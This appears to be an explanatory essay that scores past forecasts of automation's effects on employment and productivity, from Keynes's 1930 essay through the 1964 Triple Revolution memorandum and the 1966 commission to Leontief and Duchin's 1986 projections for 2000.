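# How past forecasts of automation's effects on jobs and productivity turned out

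## What the forecasts claimed to measure and how they can be scored

Automation is the use of machines, and since the mid-twentieth century increasingly of computers, to do work that people did before. Since 1930, economists, governments, consultancies and engineers have forecast its effects on employment and output. Many predicted that machines would leave large numbers of people idle, eliminate particular occupations, or put some share of all jobs at risk. A 2013 estimate, for example, put 47 percent of US employment at high risk. Other forecasts concerned productivity, where the best-known puzzle is the Solow paradox, in which heavy spending on computers did not show up in the productivity statistics of the 1980s.

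The fear behind the job forecasts is technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, trace this fear from Aristotle through Ricardo and Marx to Keynes. They also observe that economies created more jobs than they lost over the last two hundred years, although some workers were unemployed for a time or saw their skills lose value. Aggregate growth over two centuries is weak evidence of what will happen to a given occupation in a given decade, which is what most forecasters were trying to predict. Many of the dates they forecast for have now passed, so their forecasts can be compared with events, provided one knows what each forecaster was measuring.

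### Productivity and its parts

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. The standard US definitions of both are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the federal labor statistics agency's handbook. The method that connects them is growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contributions of labor, capital and TFP. The agency bases it on a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1957. For labor productivity the identity is approximately:

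growth of labor productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth of labor composition)

The shares are the fractions of total cost that go to capital and to labor. Labor composition rises when the workforce shifts toward people with more education or experience.

Figures for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) show the identity at work. In US private business outside farming, output grew 2.6 percent and hours worked 0.4 percent, so labor productivity grew 2.2 percent. Capital per hour rose 2.3 percent, and with a share of roughly 0.4 it contributed 0.9 points. Labor composition rose 0.6 percent and contributed 0.4 points. TFP supplied the remaining 0.8. (The parts add up to 2.1 because of rounding.)

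TFP is calculated as a residual, so it picks up better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as new technology. The calculation also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. A forecast that computers will raise "productivity" is ambiguous, because firms that buy many computers raise capital per hour, and with it labor productivity, even if TFP does not change. From 1987 to 2025, labor productivity grew an average of 2.0 percent a year and TFP 0.9 percent, so a forecast that was exactly right about one measure would be badly wrong about the other.

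Small errors in forecasts of annual productivity growth matter because they compound. Growth of 2.0 percent a year raises output per hour by 49 percent over twenty years, while growth of 1.5 percent raises it by 35 percent.

Growth in hours worked equals output growth minus labor productivity growth. In 2025, output grew 2.6 percent and productivity grew 2.2 percent, so hours grew about 0.4 percent. If output had not grown, the same rise in productivity would have cut hours by about 2.2 percent. Forecasters who count the labor saved by machines as lost jobs are therefore assuming that output stays the same.

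### Four claims that pass for one

A forecaster might claim that software can enter invoices into a company's accounts, that most firms will use such software by 2035, that there will be fewer bookkeeping clerks, or that fewer people in the whole economy will have jobs. Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false.

A demonstration settles whether a machine is capable of a task. Researchers often summarize capability in an exposure score, a rating of how far a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. An exposure score alone is not a forecast of job loss. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their own 47 percent figure "wasn't even a prediction", since it contained nothing about the pace of automation.

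A claim about when automation will happen needs evidence on adoption. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, a review written at MIT, lists the steps in a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey: the capability must exist, someone must develop a product that firms can buy, the product must cost less than the wages it replaces, and then it must spread. McKinsey expected a technology to take 5 to 16 years to reach half of its potential users in the last step alone. The adoption lag, which is the time between a technology being able to do a task and its wide use for that task, has often been long. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Long lags are a particular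 problem for forecasts about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which most industries use and which improve over decades.

Suppose the invoice software does spread, and takes over a third of what bookkeeping clerks do. The number of clerks falls by a third only if clients want the same amount of bookkeeping as before and the clerks do nothing else with the time. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper and clients buy 50% more of it, clerks do two-thirds of 1.5 times the original work, which employs as many of them as at the start. Economists call this extra demand the scale effect. Its size depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price or a better product, which a study of the software's abilities does not measure.

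Total employment also depends on whether workers who leave one occupation find jobs in another. Gross loss counts the jobs eliminated, and net loss subtracts the jobs created over the same period. A country that loses five million jobs to machines while six million new ones appear elsewhere has a gross loss of five million and a net gain of one million. A headline of "five million jobs lost" would be accurate but would mislead most readers because it leaves out the jobs created.

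The measured effect also depends on which firms and sectors are counted. Among the studies that Wolters reviews, one by Dauth and colleagues attributes 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014 to robots, yet finds no effect on total employment, because services gained as many jobs as manufacturing lost. Research on France found that manufacturers that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors cut jobs, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. A forecaster who looked only at the firms that bought robots would have wrongly expected industry employment to rise.

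### Forecasts that depend on other things staying equal

Many forecasts are conditional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by occupation ten years ahead, assuming full employment in the target year. These projections therefore cannot test whether technology will cause mass unemployment. The agency also does not design them to predict sudden new technologies, according to the Cleveland Fed (2026), part of the US central bank.

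Recessions, pandemics and trade also affect employment, which makes the forecasts harder to score. Testing the pattern across occupations instead of the total can sometimes avoid this problem. Coelli and Borland (2019) did this for the 47 percent estimate in *Behind the headline number*. They read the estimate as a claim about what would happen if technology were the only influence on employment, so they tested whether occupations with higher risk scores did worse than others, without requiring the number of lost jobs to match. This test is fair to the forecaster but lenient, because a set of scores could rank occupations perfectly and still exaggerate the total loss tenfold.

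### Date, quantity and benchmark

To be scored, a forecast needs a date and a quantity. The time between making the forecast and that date is its horizon. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed collections of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found many too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is hard to say whether a chess program would count. A 1987 forecast that 52.0 percent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990 is much easier to score. A wide range can make a forecast as uninformative as vague wording does. McKinsey's scenarios for 2030 ran from 10 million to 800 million displaced jobs worldwide, and few plausible outcomes would fall outside that range.

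A forecast that gives a date and a quantity can be scored by its error, the gap between forecast and outcome, but the size of the error depends on the unit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the agency's 2014 projections with employment in 2024. The agency had projected average growth of 6.5 percent, and actual growth was 12.9 percent, so it missed about half the growth. Measured by the number of workers, the error looks smaller. An occupation that started with 100 workers and grew at the average rate ended with 112.9 when the agency expected 106.5, a shortfall of under 6 percent of actual employment. Both descriptions are correct, but a critic of the projections will choose the first and a defender the second.

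Directional accuracy is how often a forecaster correctly predicts growth or decline, whatever the size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics scored 86 percent, only slightly better than the 82 percent it would have scored by predicting growth for every major occupational group, since 18 of the 22 grew. It did much worse at the harder task of predicting which occupations would grow faster than the economy. In its review of the 2008–18 projections, the Bureau reported that it had done this correctly only 52 percent of the time.

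The rule "everything grows" is a naive benchmark, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to be informative. *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses one benchmark for industries and another for occupations. The first extends a straight line through the previous ten years of employment, and the second assumes that each occupation keeps its existing share of all jobs. The agency's 2014 projections did somewhat better than the occupational benchmark. The absolute gaps between projected and actual shares of the 22 occupational groups added up to 9.6 for the agency and 11.5 for the naive rule, so the agency's elaborate model removed about a sixth of the error. Benchmarks matter just as much for bold forecasts, because predicting that an occupation will keep shrinking after thirty years of decline is no evidence of insight into technology.

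Outcomes are also hard to measure because the official US list of occupations changes. Statisticians revised it in 2010 and again in 2018, partly to capture new kinds of work. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed its 2012–22 projections, it kept only occupations that matched one to one across the lists, which may have left out some of those that technology had changed most. It has since begun to map old categories onto new ones.

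Strict calibration means that events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. About 70 percent of the things a forecaster calls 70 percent likely should occur. Muehlhauser points out that someone who is right half the time should be judged differently if the forecasts carried 50 percent confidence than if they carried 90 percent. Long-range forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and words like "likely" can mean very different ones, so strict calibration can't be measured for nearly all forecasts about automation. These forecasts can still be checked for calibration in the loose sense, the absence of systematic error, by asking whether forecasters as a group expected too much or too little, and by how much.

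### A check at the halfway point

Some of the most influential forecasts have not yet come due, and it is tempting to judge them early. Suppose that in some year an economist forecasts that 40 percent of the jobs in a group of occupations will be gone in 20 years. If employment falls at a constant rate, it must shrink by 2.5 percent a year, and by year ten 22.5 percent of the jobs should have gone. (The figure is above 20 because a constant percentage takes more jobs while there are more left to take.)

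New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) examined how American farmers adopted hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that became commercially available in the 1930s. Almost everywhere, the hybrid's share of corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around the middle and slowly again near the end. Three numbers describe such a curve: the origin (when adoption begins), the slope (how fast it proceeds) and the ceiling (where it stops). All three varied between regions, largely according to how much profit there was to be made. Hybrids covered a tenth of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa by 1936, but reached that share in parts of Alabama only after 1948.

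If job losses follow an S-shaped curve whose middle falls in year ten, half of the loss has happened by then, about 20 percent of jobs. The year-ten figure is lower only if the middle comes later. The table assumes a slope that Griliches observed in some regions, at which adoption rises from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling in eight years. It sets each ceiling so that the loss reaches 40 percent of jobs in year 20.

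| Path to a 40 percent loss | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant annual rate | 12% | 22.5% | 32% | 40% |
| S-curve with its middle in year 10 | 3% | 20% | 37% | 40% |
| S-curve with its middle in year 14 | 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 40% |

Suppose 5 percent of the jobs have gone by year ten. If nothing else has affected employment, this rules out the constant rate and the earlier S-curve, but not the forecast, because the later S-curve passes through this point. A check at year five would have been even weaker, because both S-curves are close to zero then.

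The halfway figure does show how fast employment must now fall for the forecast to come true. Going from 95 percent of the original jobs to 60 percent in the remaining ten years requires a fall of about 4.5 percent a year, nearly twice the constant rate. If employment has instead grown by 10 percent, the required fall is about 6 percent a year. An evaluator can then check whether comparable occupations have ever shrunk that fast and whether adoption has begun to accelerate. Surveys of how many firms use the technology are often more informative at this stage than employment figures, since the late S-curve implies that adoption has already reached 12 percent of its ceiling.

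A forecaster who first invokes the curve in year ten can use this defense to excuse almost any forecast, by moving the curve's midpoint a few years later. The defense is more credible if the forecaster announced the curve in advance and so risked being wrong.

### Which forecasts get examined

The history that follows covers nine groups of forecasts, chosen because they influenced public debate or policy, made checkable claims, and have at least partial data on their outcomes. They are not a random sample of what people predicted, because dramatic forecasts tend to have more influence and people remember spectacular failures best. Sixty years later, people are more likely to recall a failed prediction of mass unemployment than a correct forecast that clerical work would decline slowly. Muehlhauser noticed that writers on forecasting also choose examples selectively. Those who think it feasible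 list a few predictions that look prescient, and those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

We therefore can't infer the failure rate among all forecasts from the rate among famous ones. The size and direction of the errors can still be instructive, especially where forecasters using different methods in different decades made similar errors. Selective memory affects official projections least, because agencies publish them on a schedule and review the accurate and inaccurate ones together. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics never evaluated its projections for 2010 to 2020, because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 figures.

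## Forecasts of a workless economy, 1930 to 1966

The best-known forecast about machines and work is in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), in which the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. Meeting people's needs would then take so little labor that they might share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Keynes introduced many readers to the term "technological unemployment", but he thought the problem would be temporary. He worried more about what people would do with their free time.

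Keynes committed himself more firmly to his forecast for living standards than to the fifteen-hour week. He introduced the range for living standards with the words "I would predict" and gave it a date. He raised the fifteen-hour week later, as a way to "put off the problem" of idleness, after assuming an eightfold rise in living standards, no important wars and no important growth in population. Most commentators have still read the fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030, and it is precise enough to be scored as one.

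### Right about growth, wrong about hours

Keynes's range of a fourfold to eightfold rise over a century requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British output per head had reached 5.15 times its 1931 level by 2011. It had passed four times that level in the 1990s, at least three decades before Keynes's deadline. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that the United States was on course for the full eightfold increase. The table combines British figures from Crafts with American ones from Friedman.

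| Measure | Around 1930 | Later figure | Keynes for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British output per head (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 (2011) | 400 to 800 |
| Hours worked per year, British men | 2,500 | 1,840 (2011) | 780 |
| Average US workweek, hours | 47 | 38.5 (2012) | 15 |

Keynes's growth forecast was bolder than it looks today. British income per head had fallen slightly since the start of the First World War, according to Pecchi and Piga in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of essays by economists. Extending that trend would have meant predicting stagnation. Despite the slump, Keynes based his forecast on technical efficiency, which he thought was improving by more than 1 percent a year, and on the compound growth of capital. He was right even though his forecast assumed no major war or large rise in population, and both occurred.

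Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour workweek has so far been less accurate than a simple extension of the earlier trend. The American workweek had shrunk from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another fall of 22 hours would bring it to 25 in 2030, and another fall of the same percentage would bring it to 32. Both figures are too low so far, but they are much closer than 15 to the actual workweek. Friedman is generous in describing Keynes's forecast as roughly consistent with the earlier trend, because it implied a fall of 32 hours.

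When wages rise, workers can afford more leisure, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay. Economists call these the income effect and the substitution effect. Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would far outweigh the substitution effect. In the United States it did outweigh it for a while, since the workweek fell to just under 39 hours by 1970. Then the decline stopped, and a good explanation has to account for why it stopped when it did.

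One explanation is that work became more pleasant. In 1870 a quarter of American workers were farmers and another fifth were farm laborers, while today the two groups make up about 1 percent of the labor force. Richard Freeman, a contributor to the *Revisiting Keynes* collection, adds that many people like the company at work. Friedman objects that the move from fields and factories to offices was far advanced before the 1970s, so it cannot easily explain a sudden halt.

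Friedman argues that typical families kept working because inequality kept their incomes from growing as much as Keynes had predicted. The median American family's income grew 2.8 percent a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. At the average rate for the whole period, it would grow to about 3.5 times its starting level in a century, which is below Keynes's range.

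Slow income growth fits the dates well as an explanation for why hours stayed long, but it doesn't fit the behavior of high earners. The people whose incomes grew fastest should have cut their hours most. Freeman observes that the best-paid Americans ended up working longer hours than the worst-paid, reversing the historical pattern. Crafts reports a similar reversal in Britain, where highly educated men did 320 minutes of paid work a day in 1974 and less educated men did 356. By 2014 the figures were 332 and 318.

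Other economists blame consumption. Keynes accepted that the desire to outdo one's neighbors might be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs soon and turn to other pursuits. New products, advertising and competition for status may have kept people wanting more. This explanation fits hard-working high earners better than Friedman's does, but it has the same problem with timing as the one about pleasant work. Several causes probably operated together.

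Crafts partly defends Keynes's forecast by counting hours over a whole lifetime. A 20-year-old British man could expect fewer than 5 years of retirement in 1931 and more than 16 in 2011, mainly because people lived longer. His expected waking hours outside paid work rose by 58 percent. Keynes made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructed one from a 780-hour working year, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts predicted in the 1930s. That forecast implied a smaller increase, of 53 percent.

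That result depends on counting housework together with leisure. Men took on more housework as married women took jobs, and leisure alone rose by about 42 percent, compared with 57 percent in the constructed forecast. Longer retirement also helps explain the long working week, because people have to save for it while working.

Thirty years after Keynes's forecast, some forecasters still expected working hours to fall sharply. In 1961 the futurist Robert Theobald asked how Americans would cope if, by 2000, their living standards rose by a factor of three or four and their hours fell to the same extent, according to a 2020 history of the debate in the magazine The American Interest. By 1961, however, many Americans were more worried about losing their jobs than about having too much leisure.

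### The Triple Revolution

A ten-month recession pushed US unemployment to 7.1 percent by May 1961. That February, the *Time* article "The Automation Jobless" reported that many labor experts put much of the blame on machines (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist). The recovery was slow, and unemployment was still above 5 percent in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson.

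Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the printed memorandum lists 34 supporters. They included Theobald as well as the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the poverty writer Michael Harrington, the student activist Tom Hayden, the publisher of *Scientific American* and an auto worker from Detroit. Myrdal added that he agreed broadly but "not entirely".

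The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum concerns cybernation. The committee argued that most people can buy goods only because they have jobs. Workers who lose their jobs to machines fall back on small benefits and buy less, so firms sell less and lay off other workers, even though the machines could supply everyone. The link between jobs and income then limits output. To break that link, the committee proposed guaranteeing every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. For the transition, it also proposed public works, housing, schools and mass transit.

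As evidence, the committee cited productivity growth of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963 and unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. It estimated that 8 million people wanted jobs but had none, twice the official count. It calculated that private industry had created "through its own efforts" only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs from 1957 to 1962.

The committee's predictions were vaguer than the evidence. It gave no future unemployment rate and no date, and wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of cybernation. It did predict that productivity growth would rise further and that creating enough demand would become harder each year. If cybernation spread through services, as many authorities expected, the committee expected the private sector to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. It also predicted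 "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless the government adopted policies like those the committee proposed.

### The commission's diagnosis

Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject, and Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the auto workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make jobs obsolete. It attributed the high unemployment of the late 1950s and early 1960s to weak demand.

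The commission reasoned from a piece of arithmetic. To keep unemployment from rising, output must grow as follows:

required output growth = productivity growth + labor force growth − annual decline in hours per worker

The commission expected productivity to grow about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force about 1.9 percent over the next decade, with hours continuing to decline slowly from a past rate of 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Output would therefore have to grow more than 4 percent a year to hold unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 output had grown only 2.4 percent a year, down from 5.2 percent in the preceding six years, and unemployment had risen. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew more than 4.5 percent a year and unemployment fell, although productivity was still increasing.

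This arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, because it holds whatever the cause of unemployment. The Ad Hoc Committee could have replied that extra spending would not help people whose skills machines had made obsolete. Data on who found work when demand rose are better evidence. If machines had made the least educated unemployable, employers should have hired mainly graduates. Instead, during 1965, unemployment fell by 1.7 percentage points, to 5.9 percent, among workers with at most eight years of schooling. It fell by 0.7 points, to 4.1 percent, among high school graduates and by 0.1 points, to 1.4 percent, among college graduates.

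The commission compared the labor market to a line of applicants, with the most attractive to employers at the front. Education largely decides a person's place in the line, and total demand decides how far down it employers hire. By this reasoning, poorly educated workers were unemployed because they stood at the back, and they found jobs once employers ran out of other applicants.

The commission acknowledged that machines displaced people. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, as productivity on farms grew much faster than output. The commission wrote that many of those who left exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

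The commission was confident about the next ten years partly because new technologies were slow to take effect. Studies prepared for it suggested that a major discovery took around 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another 5 to have a large economic effect, so most technologies that would matter by 1975 should already be visible in 1966. A survey of 36 large industries found 16 that were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade, according to The American Interest.

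### Unemployment after 1961 and the projections for 1975

Unemployment was 3.8 percent when the commission reported in February 1966. The annual averages below come from *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a series in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Year | 1961 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1969 | 1971 | 1973 | 1975 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
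| US unemployment (%) | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 5.8 |

Within two years of the memorandum, unemployment had fallen to a level its signers had thought impossible under the existing economic system. The rate rose again in the 1970s, but it rose and fell with recessions and recoveries instead of climbing steadily as machines improved. Productivity growth did not accelerate as the committee had expected, and it slowed in the 1970s.

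The commission's projections for 1975, which came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, showed 88.7 million people in work, up from 70.4 million in 1964. They assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the actual rate was 8.5 percent, after a severe recession that began in late 1973. This was the largest error, though the commission had assumed that rate rather than forecast it, and had written that the level of employment would depend on public policy.

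FRED's figures for people aged 15 to 64 in 1975 allow a rough check of the projected number of jobs. They show 7.77 million unemployed and an unemployment rate of 8.56 percent, which implies a labor force of 90.8 million, of whom 83.0 million had jobs. The projection was 5.7 million jobs, or 6 percent, above that count, but the true gap was smaller because the count excludes workers over 64.

The commission's figures also imply a labor force of 91.4 million. With older workers included, the actual labor force must have been at least about that large, so the shortfall in jobs came from the recession, not from misjudging how many people would want to work.

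The same figures are strong evidence against the Ad Hoc Committee's prediction about private employers. The economy added at least 12.6 million jobs between 1964 and 1975. The commission had projected about 5 million new government jobs, and if government hired roughly that many people, the private sector added at least 7 million.

### Herbert Simon on machines and jobs

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, expected more from machines than the Ad Hoc Committee did and was much less worried about workers. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people could. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), the two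 expected these changes within about ten years.

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but The American Interest gives 1956, and a blog post, *This week in The History of AI*, traces the sentence to his book *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960. The deadline was therefore between 1976 and 1985.

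As a forecast of what machines could do, it was wrong by decades on any of these dates. The United States had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s, and the best were far weaker than a cheap modern laptop. General Motors began using an early industrial robot, the Unimate, at one of its plants in 1961, but labor was plentiful and most manufacturers did not want to pay for an unproven machine. In 1985 no machine could do the work of a nurse, a plumber or a cleaner.

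Simon, however, did not expect mass unemployment. In a 1960 essay about the corporation of 1985, he reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines should each do the work at which they are relatively best. Even if machines do everything better than people, firms gain by employing people where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon expected the share of workers in factory and clerical jobs to fall and the share in personal services to rise.

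Simon was right that people would keep working and that services would grow. Friedman reports that more than a third of American workers are now professionals or managers, up from 11 percent in 1940, and that more than two-fifths work in clerical, sales and other service jobs. But this is weak evidence that comparative advantage would keep people employed if machines could do everything, because the machines Simon expected had not arrived by 1985, his deadline.

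Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, attacked Simon's optimism on different grounds. Simon had projected an average family income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. In a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), Heilbroner extended the same 3 percent annual growth to get $56,000 by 2025 and $112,000 by 2045. He doubted that people with such incomes would keep wanting more. If demand had a limit, the scale effect would eventually end, and further automation would destroy jobs.

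Median family income in the United States grew only 0.6 percent a year from 1973 to 2007, according to Friedman's figures, and the financial crisis then reduced it. Simon was therefore too optimistic about income. The idea of a ceiling was not tested, because American families never came near the incomes at which Heilbroner thought it would be obvious.

### When a warning changes policy

Defenders of the 1964 warnings can argue that the government prevented the unemployment the Ad Hoc Committee feared. Johnson signed a large tax cut in February 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War rose soon afterward. If a forecaster warns of a disaster and the government averts it, calling the forecast a plain failure is unfair.

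How much the tax cut contributed is uncertain. The National Commission credited it and other expansionary policies with most of the improvement. But annual unemployment fell by 2.9 percentage points between 1961 and 1966, and 1.0 point of that came before 1964, as the economy recovered from recession. After that, the recovery, the tax cut and the war overlapped, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. It does fit the commission's diagnosis that demand was too weak.

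The warnings also probably did not cause the main policy response, the tax cut, because Johnson signed it almost a month before the Ad Hoc Committee sent its letter. Fear of automation more plausibly influenced the retraining program that President Kennedy proposed in May 1961. That program was to train several hundred thousand people over four years, when more than 5 million were out of work, so it could have caused only a small part of the fall in unemployment.

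Even if a warning inspired a policy, that would excuse the failed forecast only if the forecasters had expected the policy to work. The Ad Hoc Committee had considered the usual ways of raising demand and concluded that the industrial system was "no longer viable". It wanted a guaranteed income instead, which the government never adopted. The government kept income tied to jobs and raised demand through tax cuts and spending. Unemployment fell, which counts against the committee's analysis.

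The committee had written that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, and the war increased military spending. The very low unemployment of 1966 to 1969 is therefore weaker evidence against its forecast than the fall to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, when the build-up had only begun. As the war wound down, unemployment returned to between 5 and 6 percent, which was about the 1963 level rather than several times higher, although military spending remained large.

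The commission also protected its own position by writing that if unemployment crept upward, public policy would be at fault, not technological change. It could then treat the 8.5 percent unemployment rate of 1975 as a failure of government. Bell had gone further, declaring that full employment was "no problem" for a government willing to use its fiscal powers, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the 1970s.

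A forecaster can be scored fairly after a change of policy only if they said beforehand what would happen under the existing policy, which measures would alter the outcome, and by how much. The Ad Hoc Committee did part of this when it estimated that each $1 billion a year of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. But it never gave the unemployment rate it expected without such measures, so nobody can calculate how large an effect policy must have had for the forecast to have been right. Wassily Leontief, who renewed the warnings in the 1980s, included numbers and a date in his forecast.

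## Leontief and Duchin's 1986 projection of employment in 2000

Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics for developing input-output analysis, a way of calculating what each industry must buy from every other industry to produce its output. In the early 1980s he and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, used it to estimate how computers would change American employment by 2000. They reported to the National Science Foundation in 1984 and published a book, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, in 1986. They concluded, with conditions, that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. They also published their assumptions, so readers can see where the projection went wrong.

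### From purchases to jobs

An input-output table shows how much more leather, machinery and labor the economy would need to produce 10 percent more shoes, to use an example from the economics website Econlib. To calculate employment, economists start with final demand, which is what households, governments and investors buy. They then work out how much each industry must produce to meet that demand, including what other industries use up along the way. Multiplying each industry's output by the labor it needs per unit gives the number of workers.

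Suppose an economy produces only goods and services. Each dollar of goods requires 50 cents of services, such as transport and accounting, and each dollar of services requires 10 cents of goods. Final demand is $82 million of goods and $130 million of services. In millions of dollars, the two industries must then produce:

goods = 82 + 0.1 × services

services = 130 + 0.5 × goods

The solution is $100 million of goods and $180 million of services. If $1 million of output takes 5 workers in goods and 10 in services, the economy needs 2,300 workers.

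Now service firms buy computers. They need only 8 workers per $1 million of output, but they use 20 cents of goods per dollar of services, because computers are goods. Final demand stays the same.

| | Before computers | After computers |
|---|---|---|
| Goods output | $100 million | $120 million |
| Services output | $180 million | $190 million |
| Workers in goods | 500 | 600 |
| Workers in services | 1,800 | 1,520 |
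| All workers | 2,300 | 2,120 |

The economy loses 180 jobs, half the 360 that a forecaster would predict by simply cutting service employment by a fifth. The loss is smaller because making the computers employs 100 more people and supplying services to the computer makers employs another 80. If final demand also grew by 20 percent, the economy would need 2,544 workers, more than it started with but 8 percent fewer than it would need without computers.

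Leontief and Duchin modeled 89 industries, according to the US National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987). They also let investment respond to the growth of output. They could not use the model to work out how fast offices would adopt computers or how much labor each computer would save, so they estimated both from case studies and their own judgment. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) sets out Leontief and Duchin's assumptions for typists: 70 percent would have word processors by 1990, the machines would affect all of their work, and the work would take 80 percent less time. Multiplying these figures gives a 56 percent reduction in the labor needed for a given amount of typing.

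### Four scenarios

The fullest summary of the results is in *Automation of America's Offices*, a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Scenario 1, the baseline, froze technology at its 1980 level. Scenarios 2 and 3 added computers, robots and electronic office equipment, with faster adoption in Scenario 3. The table compares Scenario 3 with the baseline.

| Workers needed, relative to frozen technology | 1990 | 2000 |
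|---|---|---|
| All workers | −8.5% (over 11 million) | −11.7% (over 20 million) |
| Professionals | +5.5% | +21.5% |
| Managers | −13.9% | −41% |
| Clerical workers | −32.4% | −45% |

In Scenario 3, total employment still rose 76 percent between 1978 and 2000, so these are not falls from the level of the 1980s. It rose because Leontief and Duchin assumed that final demand would grow strongly. Meeting that demand would have required more workers than the 157.4 million they expected to be available, so they added Scenario 4, which kept the technology of Scenario 3 but cut final demand to a level the labor force could supply. The cut in 2000 was 17.8 percent.

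Leontief and Duchin warned that if schools and employers kept training people for the 1978 mix of occupations, over 5 million clerical workers and 744,000 managers could be out of work in 1990, while about as many jobs in other occupations went unfilled.

### Employment by occupation in 2000

The Economic Policy Institute's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007* gives actual shares for 1979 and 1999. Its 1979 shares are within half a percentage point of the ones Leontief and Duchin used for 1978, so the categories are close enough to compare.

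| Share of employment | Leontief and Duchin, 1978 | Scenario 3, 2000 | Actual, 1979 | Actual, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and technicians | 15.6% | 19.8% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Managers | 9.5% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| Clerical workers | 17.8% | 11.4% | 17.7% | 15.5% |

Leontief and Duchin were nearly right about professionals' share of employment. They also correctly projected that the clerical share would fall, even though it had roughly doubled in the previous forty years, but the fall they projected was almost three times the actual one. They expected managers' share to fall too, but it rose to twice the level they projected.

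The projections were even less accurate for production workers. In Scenario 3, craft workers, machine operatives and laborers each gained a larger share of employment. Their actual combined share fell from 32.7 to 24.5 percent. Part of that drop came from imports, which the model excluded by having American workers meet all demand.

Assuming that every group kept its 1978 share would have been more accurate than this projection. For the three groups in the table, the gaps between the projected and actual shares add up to 12.3 percentage points, compared with 10.2 under the no-change assumption. Including production workers would widen the difference.

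The timing was also wrong. Five million surplus clerical workers in 1990, out of the 124 million jobs that Leontief and Duchin projected for that year, would have lowered the clerical share of employment by about 4 points. The actual share fell 0.8 points between 1979 and 1989, and by 2007 it had fallen only 3.5 points.

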